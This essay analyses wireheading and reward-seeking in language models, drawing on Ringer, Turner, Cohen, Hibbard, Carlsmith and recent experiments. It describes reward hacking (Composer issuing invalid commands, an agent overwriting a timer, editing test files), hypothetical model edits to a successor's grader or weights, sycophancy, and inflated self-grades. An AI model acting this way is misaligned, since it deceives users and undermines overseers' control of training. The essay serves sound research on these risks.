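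The comparison with breeding is accurate about when reward acts, since reward affects later behaviour and not the attempt that earned it. But breeding selects among many dogs, while policy-gradient training changes one network. In the two-answer example, a wrong answer moved that network towards the right answer as far as a correct answer would have. A breeder also can't see what made a dog sit, whereas the gradient measures how much each weight contributed to the answer.

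Ringer also says that a model will not learn the goal "get more reward" because it never sees the reward, but that doesn't follow. A student can work for a mark that the university will post after the course ends, even if she has never seen any of her marks.

In his own account of how training could go wrong, Ringer describes a hypothetical model that chooses its actions to serve an internal goal that closely matches the score a human overseer would give. Training would favour such a model, and it might deceive the overseer if that raised the score. So Ringer gives a reason not to assume that every trained model wants reward, but he does not show that none will.

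### Turner on what reward does to a network

Ringer wrote his essay partly to restate Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner proposes replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", to avoid implying something pleasant that an agent would naturally want. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that were guiding the robot at the time, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin.

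Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but Turner asks why the robot would want that, since training has strengthened its handling of rubbish and never its decisions to get the button pressed. He therefore sees reward as a schedule for shaping a network, not as a statement of what the network should value.

Mathematically, training can be described as maximising reward, since the training program raises expected reward, on average, with each small step. The network itself only turns text into token probabilities, and nothing in the update requires that computation to refer to reward.

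Turner has corrected the essay twice. It originally said that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he wrote that this is not true in general, and changed the text to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The old wording could mislead in the two-answer example, where a reward of 0 for answer B strengthened answer A, which the network had not given.

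In September 2023, Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. A model-free method adjusts the policy from the results of actual attempts, without using a model of the environment to predict what other actions would lead to. AIXI does make such predictions, and he agrees that the classic argument applies to it. He writes that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward function is something like a constant. But he doesn't think AIXI resembles any system that people are likely to train.

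This restriction matters because a model-free method can strengthen only behavior that the network has some chance of trying. Suppose a network has a one-in-a-million chance of rigging its reward on each attempt, and training consists of 100,000 attempts. If other updates leave that chance unchanged, there is about a 90% probability that the network never rigs its reward, and so training never reinforces rigging. An AIXI-like agent doesn't have to try rigging by chance first, because it can work out in advance that rigging would increase its reward.

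Language models fall somewhere between these cases. They learn through policy gradients, but their training data includes text about reward and they can reason about what might raise it, so they may try things that a network trained from scratch would not. Turner wrote in 2022 that pretraining changes the starting point in a way he had not yet analysed. The update rule doesn't settle whether such a model would come to want reward.

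### Cohen's reply

In the Hear This Idea interview, the hosts put Ringer's and Turner's arguments to Michael Cohen. He suggested avoiding the word "reward" and considering an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games. In the first part of each game, the agent must learn what counts as success by treating something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. Cohen considers this enough for his argument, whatever the score is called.

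Cohen's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that wireheading disappears once we describe training correctly. But it does not contradict Ringer's account of the mechanism, because the score that the agent reads on the screen while it works may not be the number that changes its weights. An agent can also learn its goal without a score. A released language model usually learns what to do from a written instruction, and can start on the task without first finding out which actions earn points.

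Cohen's second answer was about ability. If an agent gets far more reward than any person could, he asked, "is that really going to happen without trying?" It probably won't, at least on hard tasks. But Cohen accepts that an agent can get a great deal of reward by trying to write correct code or win at chess. Where someone else would say that the chess player just wants to win, he would say that it believes reward comes from winning, and he regards these as the same claim. He prefers his wording because it raises the question of why the agent never considered other sources of reward.

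The hosts also raised evolution, which Turner uses as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but it produced people who mostly care about other things. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and acts only on lives people actually lead, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate sperm banks in advance and train a policy to exploit them.

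That describes a model-based method, but Turner's essay now covers only model-free ones. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which algorithms developers will use. Policy-gradient training on real attempts is closer to evolution, in that it can correct a policy only in situations that come up in training. Developers can partly make up for this by building a wide range of training tasks.

Even model-free training can favour a policy that aims at the reward. Suppose one of the ten tests for the median function is wrong, and gives the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 2 instead of 2.5. A network that tries to write a correct function fails that test and gets 0, while one that tries to work out what the grader will accept may return 2 and get 1. If the tests were all right, both approaches would earn the same reward and the update would strengthen whichever one the network used, but the wrong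 test makes the update favour aiming at the grader. The network doesn't need to see its reward for this to happen, but it does need to already have some tendency to think about graders.

### Conversations that someone grades later

Some of what people do with a released model becomes reward in later training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT. For this update, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

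OpenAI initially judged that users' clicks and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' approval had thus affected the model's behaviour through reward, but only in the new version.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has shortened this cycle enough to release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result.

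Reward hacking also appeared in this system. Composer sometimes has to issue commands, such as one to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid negative rewards. Jackson and colleagues write that the model "figured out" this trick, but the update rule could produce it without any insight. Each failure after a genuine attempt at a hard task made such attempts less likely. Nothing similarly discouraged invalid commands, so they would become more likely, since probabilities add up to 1. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether Composer also reasoned about its reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

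A model in use might also behave differently because it expects someone to grade the conversation later. Whether it does depends on what it has learned to pursue. At Cursor, sessions can soon affect the weights. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit, so a developer who works all day could start with one version of Composer and finish with another trained partly on the morning's sessions.

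## What wireheading could mean for a model whose weights are fixed

A model in use has no training reward to seize, but it does read scores, compute internal states and judge its own work, and it may have access to the code that will train its successor. Each of these offers something that resembles wireheading. Four features of the classic case help to judge how close the resemblance is. An agent that uses a delusion box has all of them:

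1. A signal reaches the agent.
2. The agent's own actions can set that signal.
3. The signal comes apart from its purpose, so it rises while the thing its designers wanted to measure does not.
4. The agent gains by its own standard, because whatever picks its actions counts the false signal as success.

The last feature rules out accidents. A cleaning robot that backs into a wall and blocks its dirt sensor will read "no dirt" from then on, but this is wireheading only if the robot acts to get clean readings.

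### A false score in the context

A model falsifies a score in its context when it causes itself to read a better number or verdict than an honest measurement would give, without improving the thing being measured. In one case, an AI agent told to minimise a function's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned 0 regardless of the function's speed.

The agent succeeded if training had left it with a tendency to make the reading small, but if it was trying to give someone a fast function, it failed and the false reading hid the failure. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, so the important question is how a network with fixed weights uses the scores it reads.

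Suppose a developer uses REINFORCE to train a small network on a two-armed bandit, which is a slot machine with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. The network takes no input and only outputs a choice of lever, and it learns to pull left every time. If the developer then stops training and someone swaps the rewards, the network will keep pulling left and getting 0, because it receives no information about the rewards and its weights no longer change.

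Suppose the developer instead trains a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, and feeds it the past payouts as input. The training method is the same, but the levers swap payouts many times during training. If they swap again after training ends, the network keeps pulling the old lever a few times, perhaps five, and then abruptly moves to the better one. Its weights do not change.

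An ideal player might wait for five failures before changing levers. Suppose the good lever pays out 80% of the time and the bad lever 20%, and the player starts out believing there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the levers have swapped. A failed pull on the left has a probability of 80% if they have swapped and 20% if they haven't, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. The odds start at 1 to 999. After four failures they are 256 to 999, and after five they are 1,024 to 999, which makes the right lever the better bet. The network doesn't need to do this calculation, because a crude rule, such as changing levers after five failures in a row, might earn enough reward for training to produce it.

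Turner limited his claim about reward to model-free algorithms such as REINFORCE. But REINFORCE trained this network, and the network behaves as though it predicts which lever will give a reward. A model-free algorithm can therefore produce a policy that keeps tracking reward after the algorithm stops running.

Such a network could also wirehead. Suppose someone disconnects the left lever and rewires the right one so that it gives no reward but writes a 1 into the network's input. After a few failures on the left, the network would move to the right lever and stay there, because it learned in training to stay wherever the 1s keep appearing. All four features are present, although the weights are fixed and there is no training reward. However, the network would not look for the rewired lever while the left one still worked, because it has learned to leave a lever only when that lever fails.

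Other networks take reward as an instruction. A decision transformer learns from records of past play in which each step is labelled with the total reward that came afterwards. To use it, an operator enters a target total, and the network produces the kind of actions that preceded such totals in the records. The software subtracts rewards from the target as they arrive. If the operator enters 10 points and the network fakes a reading of 10 on its first move, the target drops to 0, and the network starts to imitate players who earned no further points. The network gains nothing from the false reading, because its training never favoured high readings over low ones.

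Language models can also read rewards in their context, and some researchers think the models learn from them, which they call in-context reinforcement learning. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes the underlying hypothesis that a network with fixed weights carries out a reinforcement learning procedure on the history in its context. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) describes a way to train networks to do this. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) used ordinary language models instead. They gave the model a numerical reward after each answer, and in the next round they showed it all its earlier answers with their rewards. The answers improved as the list grew, which the researchers took as evidence that the model was optimising the reward.

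In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rewards were what made models improve. The models worked on coding problems and a text-based simulation of school science, with a growing list of past attempts and rewards in the context. In some runs the researchers reversed the rewards, so that the worst attempt carried the best score. In others they replaced the rewards with random numbers or removed them. The models improved almost as much with false rewards, or none, as with true ones.

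The researchers then gave six models a fixed list of attempts at each coding problem and changed only the rewards. The list helped in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. The true rewards beat both the reversed and random rewards in only 14 of those 147. A tie counted against the true rewards, so this test could miss small effects.

A finer measurement did find an effect of the reward. Showing a model an attempt made it more likely to write the same program again, and the reward beside the attempt shifted that tendency in the expected direction, but by at most about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all. Position mattered much more, since moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the share of outputs that repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

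For these models, a number labelled "reward" is a weak hint about which example to copy, and a false number would gain them little. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models or models trained for in-context reinforcement learning, and the bandit network shows how much such training can matter. A coding agent also has a more ordinary reason to respond to scores, because it is often instructed to make the tests pass. An agent that has learned to treat passing tests as the goal can achieve it by editing the test file, whereas one that treats passing tests as evidence that the code works would lose that evidence.

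### A reward in later training

A frozen model can also influence future training by changing the code, data or records that a training process will use, or by changing the weights directly. For example, a company might use a released model to maintain the software that trains the next version. While fixing an unrelated bug, the model could edit the grader so that every attempt at the median task gets a reward of 1.

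This reintroduces a reward, and the model controls it. But the reward never reaches the copy that made the edit, which may finish its session long before the training starts.

The edit also has a limited effect on the successor. If the training program compares attempts with each other, equal rewards leave the weights unchanged. If it instead uses a running average as its baseline, the effect shrinks with each attempt. For example, suppose every reward is 1, and the average starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way to the new reward after each attempt. The first advantages are then 0.5, 0.45 and about 0.41, and after 22 attempts the advantage is below 0.05. In the meantime, the updates strengthen whatever the successor did, whether or not the code worked.

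Fixing the reward at its maximum therefore soon stops the successor from learning anything from that task. A model that wanted its successor to keep its present habits would have a reason to do this. A model that wanted to change the successor would do better to leave most of the grader alone and give a reward of 1 only for the behaviour it preferred. In both cases, the model would be using the reward to control what another network does.

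Direct changes to weights are further from wireheading because there is no reward signal for the model to seize. A model that could edit weights, like the one Fan, He and colleagues tested, could give a successor new habits, which would be a serious breach of control.

A model might influence later training without access to code, for instance by flattering customers whose reactions the developer will turn into rewards. Africa and Ting suggest that a model that understood its situation might inflate its self-grades, even when they had no effect on its reward, to gain people's trust or influence which data the developer selects for training.

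The model gains from any of this only if it cares about what happens after its own session. Ring and Orseau's agent had an obvious reason to protect its future, because it would receive the rewards itself. A frozen copy will receive none, so it would have to care about later versions, or about rewards that only they will receive. Having fixed weights neither prevents nor creates such a concern.

### An internal state that works like reward

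In Olds's experiments, the current acted directly on the rat's brain. The closest equivalent in a language model is a change to its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Unlike the weights, activations change with each text. Researchers can alter them by steering, which means adding a chosen vector of numbers to them while the network runs. A model would wirehead internally if it produced the activations that normally accompany success without succeeding, and did so for the sake of those activations.

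Some activations do carry information about success. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied the value of a half-finished answer, meaning the probability that the model will reach the right result if it continues. They trained a small extra network to estimate this value from the language model's activations, and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons carried enough information for the estimate. They called these value neurons. Another small group tracked how the value changed from one paragraph to the next, according to the formula

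*δ*ₜ = *γ* · *V*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₋₁)

Here *V*(*s*ₜ) is the value after paragraph *t*, and *γ* is a discount factor. If *γ* is 1, an insight that raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8 gives a *δ* of 0.5, and a mistake that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 gives −0.6. The researchers named this group dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected reward.

Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero, choosing the top value neurons. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The model may use its forecast of success to reason, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons whose activations are unusually large.

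These neurons hold a forecast, and raising it would not make an answer more likely to be right. A model that increased the activity of its own value neurons might just become overconfident.

In a second line of work, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, used reward to train language models to move through mazes of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. In one version, a triangular ruler brought a positive reward, a card index a negative one, and a receipt was neutral. They called the rewarded tile gold and the punished tile mold. They recorded activations at moves that led to each tile and used the differences to compute a gold vector and a mold vector.

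The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding the mold vector to a model's activations in tasks unrelated to the maze made the model describe itself more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and keep going back over its own reasoning. The gold vector had the opposite effects. The results held when the researchers swapped which emoji earned reward, so they did not depend on the pictures. The vectors also worked on models that had never seen the maze, and in those models the activations leaned towards gold on correct answers and towards mold on wrong ones.

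Han and colleagues conclude that training drew on an estimate the models already had of how well things are going relative to their goals. They call this estimate functional welfare and do not claim that the models experience anything. It is a better candidate for an internal reward than the value neurons are, because reward in training acted on it and it affects behaviour across many tasks. But most of the effects also appeared when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with training on examples, so reward is not the only training signal that acts on the estimate.

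A state can also drive behaviour without being its goal. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) survey studies of such states. In one study, steering a model towards desperation raised its rate of reward hacking from 5% to 70%. They note that the steering changed neither the model's goals nor its understanding of the situation. The increase does not mean that the model cheats in order to feel less desperate. They also found that states which arise without steering are weaker and less consistent.

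To test whether a model acts for the sake of an internal state, researchers have to give it some control over that state. Berg and Kaiser did this in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) with OLMo-2-32B, a model with published weights. They describe the experiment as a test of a simple form of wireheading. They built a steering vector from short passages about positive states such as contentment and negative ones such as dread. The model first wrote text while being steered with the vector, without being told what this "adjustment" did. They then gave it two tools, one to apply the adjustment and one to clear it.

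The model cleared strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4–5% for positive steering and about 7% for steering in random directions. But it did not seek out the positive state. Given the chance while unsteered, it applied positive steering in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had no earlier exposure to steering, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The classic agent would have both cleared the negative steering and applied the positive, since it takes any action that raises its reward.

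Even the removals can be explained in more than one way. The steering was usually still on when the model decided whether to clear it, and a vector built from passages about distress might make the model more likely to call a reset tool without comparing two states. Steering with random vectors does not test this possibility.

Another experiment by Berg and Kaiser avoids the problem because the steering was off when the model chose. The model's context described visits to two places with meaningless names, and they steered the model only while it processed the visits to one of them. In most of the seven models they tried, positive steering made that place more attractive later and negative steering made it less attractive, even though the visible text was identical.

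However, steering moved the model's choice by about as much when the same passages described visits by a person named Maya instead of the model's own visits. The models seem to have stored the state as a good or bad quality of the place. That is enough to influence a choice, but it gives little support to the idea that the model was looking after its own state.

At a hackathon in 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let two Qwen3 models apply any of 40 vectors to themselves, with names such as "blissful", "melancholic" and "creative". When free to explore, both models most often chose "creative", "focused" and "curious". In early runs they often applied vectors so strongly that they could no longer operate the tool for clearing them, so the researchers added a monitor to step in. The models also acted intoxicated when the tools secretly did nothing, so much of their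 behaviour was probably role-play, even though it may look like that of Olds's rats.

In ordinary tasks, neither model used the vectors unprompted. When a simulated user kept rejecting its work, the smaller model used them in up to 68% of runs. The vectors it chose in those runs included "dumbed_down" and "ego_death", which an agent trying to maximise anything like reward would be unlikely to choose.

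In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) gave steered models two buttons, one of which removed a vector associated with pain. After each press the model read only the word "Done", so it had to learn from the effect of the press. The steering changed how the models used the buttons. But the researchers had first trained the models on 1,684 pairs of examples to stop them from answering that an AI feels no pain, and that training may also have taught them to act as if they feel pain.

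The experiment most like the rats' lever, from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* study, used pictures instead of steering. Researchers adjusted an image's pixels until a model preferred it to almost anything else. The resulting "euphoric" images look like noise to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas and smiling faces.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, describes a test in which models could choose to see these images again. A model picked repeatedly among four unlabelled options. One led to euphoric images, two led to ordinary pictures that the model liked to different degrees, and one led to images designed to repel it. The model had to try every option in the first four rounds, and then it could choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three models picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random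 choice.

The Center for AI Safety calls this addiction-like behaviour. It is partly built in, because the researchers designed the images to win this kind of choice. An image made for one model also has little effect on another, which suggests that it exploits a quirk in how a particular network ranks its inputs. But classic wireheading also involves finding an input that an agent ranks highly although it serves no purpose. The models had to work out which option produced that input, and then kept choosing that option.

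None of this settles whether anything feels good to a model. In *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, says that models' apparent feelings might belong to a character the system is playing. The comparison with wireheading doesn't depend on the answer, because a delusion box would attract Ring and Orseau's agent whether or not it felt anything.

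A released model normally has no steering tools or supply of euphoric images, but it can change its activations by writing. Each word it writes becomes input for the next, and Berg and Kaiser found that cheerful or gloomy descriptions of a place changed later choices even when the model reread them without steering. A model that writes "all tests pass, the problem is solved" may therefore alter its later behaviour, whether or not the sentence is true.

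### Success by the model's own standard

A model often has to decide for itself when a task is done. It picks a standard, applies it to its own work, and stops when the work passes. This starts to resemble wireheading when the standard is so easy to meet that passing doesn't show the user got what they asked for.

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median and supplies no tests. The model writes three tests, all using lists with an odd number of entries. The function passes, and the model reports that it has finished. But given the list 1, 2, 3 and 4, the function returns 2 instead of 2.5. The model relied on a signal it had created itself, and that signal did not show whether the function did what the user wanted.

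But a careful programmer who forgot about even-length lists would have done the same. The model would be wireheading only if it chose easy tests because they were easy to pass. One way to check would be to offer it stricter tests that took no extra effort to run. Avoiding them would suggest that its goal was a clean result rather than a working function.

In Africa and Ting's experiment, the models whose self-grades had no effect on reward overrated their summaries. But on arithmetic and film reviews, which have clear right answers, their grades were close to their true accuracy or below it. This is some evidence against a general preference for high marks, which should have raised the grades on all three tasks. The pattern fits better with the models misjudging vague tasks, or with the outside measure being harsh.

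Song and colleagues also had models produce the rewards that went into their own context, and the answers still improved. A model that aimed only to maximize the reward could have given its first answer full marks and repeated it. The improvement does not prove that the models graded honestly, because Kwon and colleagues found that past attempts help even when the rewards shown with them are wrong. Still, having complete control over the rewards did not stop the models from getting better at the task.

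A false report of success can do harm for other reasons. A user may rely on broken code, or a company may release a model because of the inflated grades it gave itself. In both cases the report misleads somebody else, so the problem is deception or error rather than wireheading.

### Which of these deserve the name

| Candidate | Does a signal reach the model? | Can the model set it? | Does it come apart from its purpose? | Does the model gain by its own standard? |
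|---|---|---|---|---|
| False score in the context | Yes | Often | Yes | Only if it has learned to act for the score |
| Altered training or weights | No, any reward goes to a later version | Only with access to the training or influence over graders | Yes, if it falsifies a reward | Only if it cares about later versions |
| Altered internal state | Yes, inside the network | With special tools, or through the inputs it chooses | Yes | Perhaps, but the evidence is mixed |
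| Success by its own standard | Yes, it reads its own verdict | Yes | Sometimes | It meets its standard, but may have chosen the standard honestly |

Falsifying a score counts as wireheading when the network has learned to pursue that score, as the bandit network has. The agent that overwrote its timer tampered with a measurement, but this was wireheading only if the agent was pursuing the timer's reading. For most language models, a number labelled "reward" in the context seems to have too little influence to count as something the model pursues, although a test result that the instructions tell the model to achieve might count.

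Falsifying the rewards used in later training is reward tampering. It would be wireheading in the full sense only if the model treated the later version's reward as its own. Rewriting a successor's weights directly is different, because it need not involve a reward.

Changing an internal state is closest to what the rats did, and it would count as wireheading if a model sought the state for its own sake. Models' choices of euphoric images come closest to this, but researchers had to make the images and offer them to the models. OLMo-2-32B, which could steer itself directly, did not clearly seek the positive state.

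A model that declares success by its own standard is wireheading only if it lowers that standard in order to pass. Otherwise it has made a mistake about the task, which better tests would correct.

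## Pursuing reward as an idea rather than as an input

A model with fixed weights could still pursue reward if it has learned what reward is. It could choose actions for the reward it expects them to earn, without ever receiving any, much as a student works for a mark she hasn't seen.

An agent pursues reward as a percept if it chooses actions for the inputs they will bring, as Ring and Orseau's agent does. An agent pursues reward as a concept if its model of the world represents something as reward and it chooses actions that it expects to bring that thing about. This agent may learn from a score on a screen that it has succeeded, but it treats the score only as evidence.

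If reward disappears from the observations, Ring and Orseau's agent has no goal left, while an agent with a concept of reward loses some evidence about reward but keeps its goal.

### Hibbard's agent

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes to remedy wireheading by giving an agent a goal of this second kind. Hibbard starts with the example of his own dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He based this on his picture of the world, not on what he was sensing at the time. Because he wanted the dogs to be well, he also had a reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they were.

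Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment. It considers programs that could explain its history *h* of actions and observations, and picks the program *q* with the highest value of *P*(*h* | *q*) · *ρ*(*q*). Here *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would produce that history, and *ρ*(*q*) is larger for shorter programs. The program has internal states *z*, which stand for things in the world, including some that the agent can't observe. The agent then calculates

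*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*(*h*, *z*), summed over every possible *z*

It gives a score *u*(*h*, *z*) to each way the world might be, and weights the scores by probability.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world contains a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent sees the variable, guesses its next value, and gets a utility of 1 for each correct guess. The agent can be sure of three guesses in four and has a 50% chance of getting the fourth right, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

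The agent also has a delusion box that can replace its observation with "true" or "false". If it leaves the box on, it can't see the variable, so it guesses right only half the time. Its average utility falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

A small change to the goal would reverse this choice. If the agent got a utility of 1 whenever its guess matched its next *observation*, it could use the box to make every observation match its last guess, and its average utility would be 1.

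Hibbard's other example is closer to a frozen model's situation, because the agent's goal depends on a variable that it never observes and has to infer from two others that it can see. The world follows a regular cycle but has a 1% chance of departing from it at each step, so old observations become unreliable. The agent again leaves the box off, because using it would make its inferences worse.

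These two examples don't prove a result about all such agents. Hibbard points out that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need observations, so it would lose nothing by using the box. The designers must also describe the goal before the agent learns its model, and the agent may fail if the description matches nothing in that model.

Hibbard's agent has no use for false observations of its goal, but it might still tamper with a computer if its goal is a number stored there. One commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* argued that an agent with a model of the world would not break its camera to avoid seeing rubbish, because the rubbish would still be there. Another replied that this depends on whether the agent values states of the world in which it has interfered with the source of its reward. Both are right about the agents they describe.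 Breaking the camera does nothing for an agent that wants clean floors, but an agent has good reason to write to a file if what it wants is for the file to contain a 1.

### Five cases

Whether an agent counts a result as success depends on what it represents as reward. Consider a model in training and five possible outcomes of the median task:

1. The function fails, and the training program records and uses a reward of 0. But the model has rigged its own screen to show a 1.
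2. The function fails, and the training program uses the 0 to update the weights. Later, a script that the model left behind changes the stored record to 1, but the model never sees it.
3. The function fails and the record shows 0. But the model has exploited a bug that makes the training program update the weights as if the reward were 1.
4. The function is wrong for lists with an even number of entries, but the tests include only odd ones. The grader passes it, and the training program records and uses a 1. The model never sees the result.
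5. The function is correct, but nobody grades it.

| What the agent wants | Fake number on screen | Record raised unseen | Weights reinforced despite low record | Grader fooled | Good work, ungraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To read a high number | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A high number in the record | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| An update that reinforces its actions | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
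| A pass from the grader | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Work that the grader would pass | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A working function | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the agent that wants to read a high number is pursuing a percept, and only it gains from the rigged screen. The agent that wants a working function isn't pursuing reward at all. The other four each have a different concept of reward. The bug comes from Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay on what trained models might pursue. *Fitness-Seekers* predicts that an agent seeking the reward used in the update would exploit the bug even if the logged reward stayed low.

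Every row of the table is different, so these cases would be enough to tell the six agents apart. They are much harder to tell apart in ordinary training. When a correct function passes sound tests, the training program records a 1 and reinforces the attempt, so all the agents succeed except perhaps the one that wants to read the number. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might fake good behaviour in training, Carlsmith (2023) treats the parts of the reward process together because they are so closely correlated in training. But he expects that models caring about different parts could behave very differently elsewhere.

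Carlsmith also distinguishes concepts of reward in other ways. If a developer grades only one episode in ten, an agent that wants actual reward has a reason to get its episode graded, but an agent that wants to act in a way that *would* earn reward does not. An agent might also want reward under the rules of 2023, even in 2024, or under whatever rules currently apply. An agent that wants reward under the current rules has a reason to influence them. Carlsmith thinks this kind of agent is more likely, because training in 2024 would correct a model that still followed the old rules.

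His last distinction is between a real process on a computer and an imagined one, such as the verdict of an ideal panel of judges. An agent that cares about the real process has a clear incentive to interfere with it. It is harder to predict what an agent would do to win the approval of imagined judges.

### How a concept could replace the input

The argument that training could give a model such a goal has four premises:

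1. Language models learn about reward from text.
2. They have thoughts directed at reward during training.
3. Training reinforces those thoughts.
4. The resulting habit carries over to situations outside training.

If all four are true, a model could act on its beliefs about reward although reward was never one of its inputs.

The claim about text is the best supported, but a model can know what reward is without wanting it. To pursue reward, it must also work out that a grader will score its answer and what that grader is likely to check.

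In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) expect any capable model to develop a clear concept of its grader, because the grader assigns its reward. This is plausible for coding tasks with tests but less obvious for advice or conversation, where a model might learn what people like without distinguishing the person it is talking to from the grader.

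What models learn from text also led Turner to withdraw one of his arguments. His 2022 essay defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would choose the brain's reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself. Turner claimed that reinforcement learning would not produce agents that mainly valued reward, and part of his case was about timing:

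1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so an agent must already be thinking about reward before training can make reward its goal.
2. Early in training, an agent knows nothing about reward. Training therefore strengthens its thoughts about other things, such as rubbish and bins.
3. By the time it understands reward, it already has other goals. An agent that cares about clearing rubbish can foresee that pressing its own reward button would make it care about the button instead, so it leaves the button alone.

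People seem to fit this pattern. They care about their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, and most don't then decide to stimulate it directly.

In 2025, Turner wrote that he no longer accepted the timing argument. He had been thinking of a robot that learns from scratch, whereas a language model has been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present from the first episode, and training can strengthen them like any others. He also suggested that models might learn from their training text that clever AIs seek reward, and then seek it themselves because they regard themselves as clever AIs.

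Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. He would count this prediction as wrong only if a model, without instructions or special training to maximise reward, chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

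His correction removes a reason to think that reward can't become a model's goal, but doesn't show that reward will become one. A language model begins reinforcement learning with concepts of correct code and helpful advice as well as reward. Turner had asked why a robot that puts rubbish away in a blue room would learn to pursue reward rather than blue walls. For a language model, the answer depends on which thoughts it has and which improve its score.

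Some models think about their graders during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied such reasoning in OpenAI's o3 and newer models. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. OpenAI reports that metagaming increased during part of the training meant to improve o3's abilities. A discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* quotes a finding that reasoning about the reward process also increased when safety-trained models received more training of this kind.

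These thoughts are harder to interpret. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training text. It may also want reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Schoen and Nitishinskaya acknowledge that metagaming can be hard to classify as an end or a means, and the critique *models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether their transcripts show metagaming at all. A programmer who reads the tests to learn what a customer wants is also thinking about the grader, but her goal is to satisfy the customer.

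Comparisons with human cheating can make the step from thinking about reward to wanting it look easier than it is. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, objected to an analogy with people who already want money. He argued that a network doesn't start out wanting reward, and that at first reward only updates it.

When a test is wrong, as in the median example, thinking about the grader can raise the model's score, and training then reinforces that thinking. If one task in ten has a faulty test, a model that tries to satisfy the grader scores 0.1 higher on average than one that tries to write working code.

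If *p* is the probability that the network aims at the grader, the update rule for two answers pushes it towards doing so with a strength of

*p* · (1 − *p*) · 0.1

This is about 0.001 at *p* = 0.01 and 0.025 at *p* = 0.5, about 25 times as strong. If *p* is 0, there is no push, so any initial tendency from pretraining matters.

Thinking about the grader might also waste effort. Suppose it lowers the network's success rate on tasks with sound tests from 100% to 95%. If *f* is the share of tasks with faulty tests, aiming at the grader increases reward only when *f* > 0.05 · (1 − *f*), or when *f* is above about 4.8%. Better tests could therefore make training discourage these thoughts.

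Developers can also reduce the advantage of aiming at the grader by changing the training instructions, a method called inoculation prompting. If the instructions allow the model to pass the tests by any means, a model that follows instructions can score just as well. But Højmark and colleagues note that the method can still lead to undesirable behaviour in other situations.

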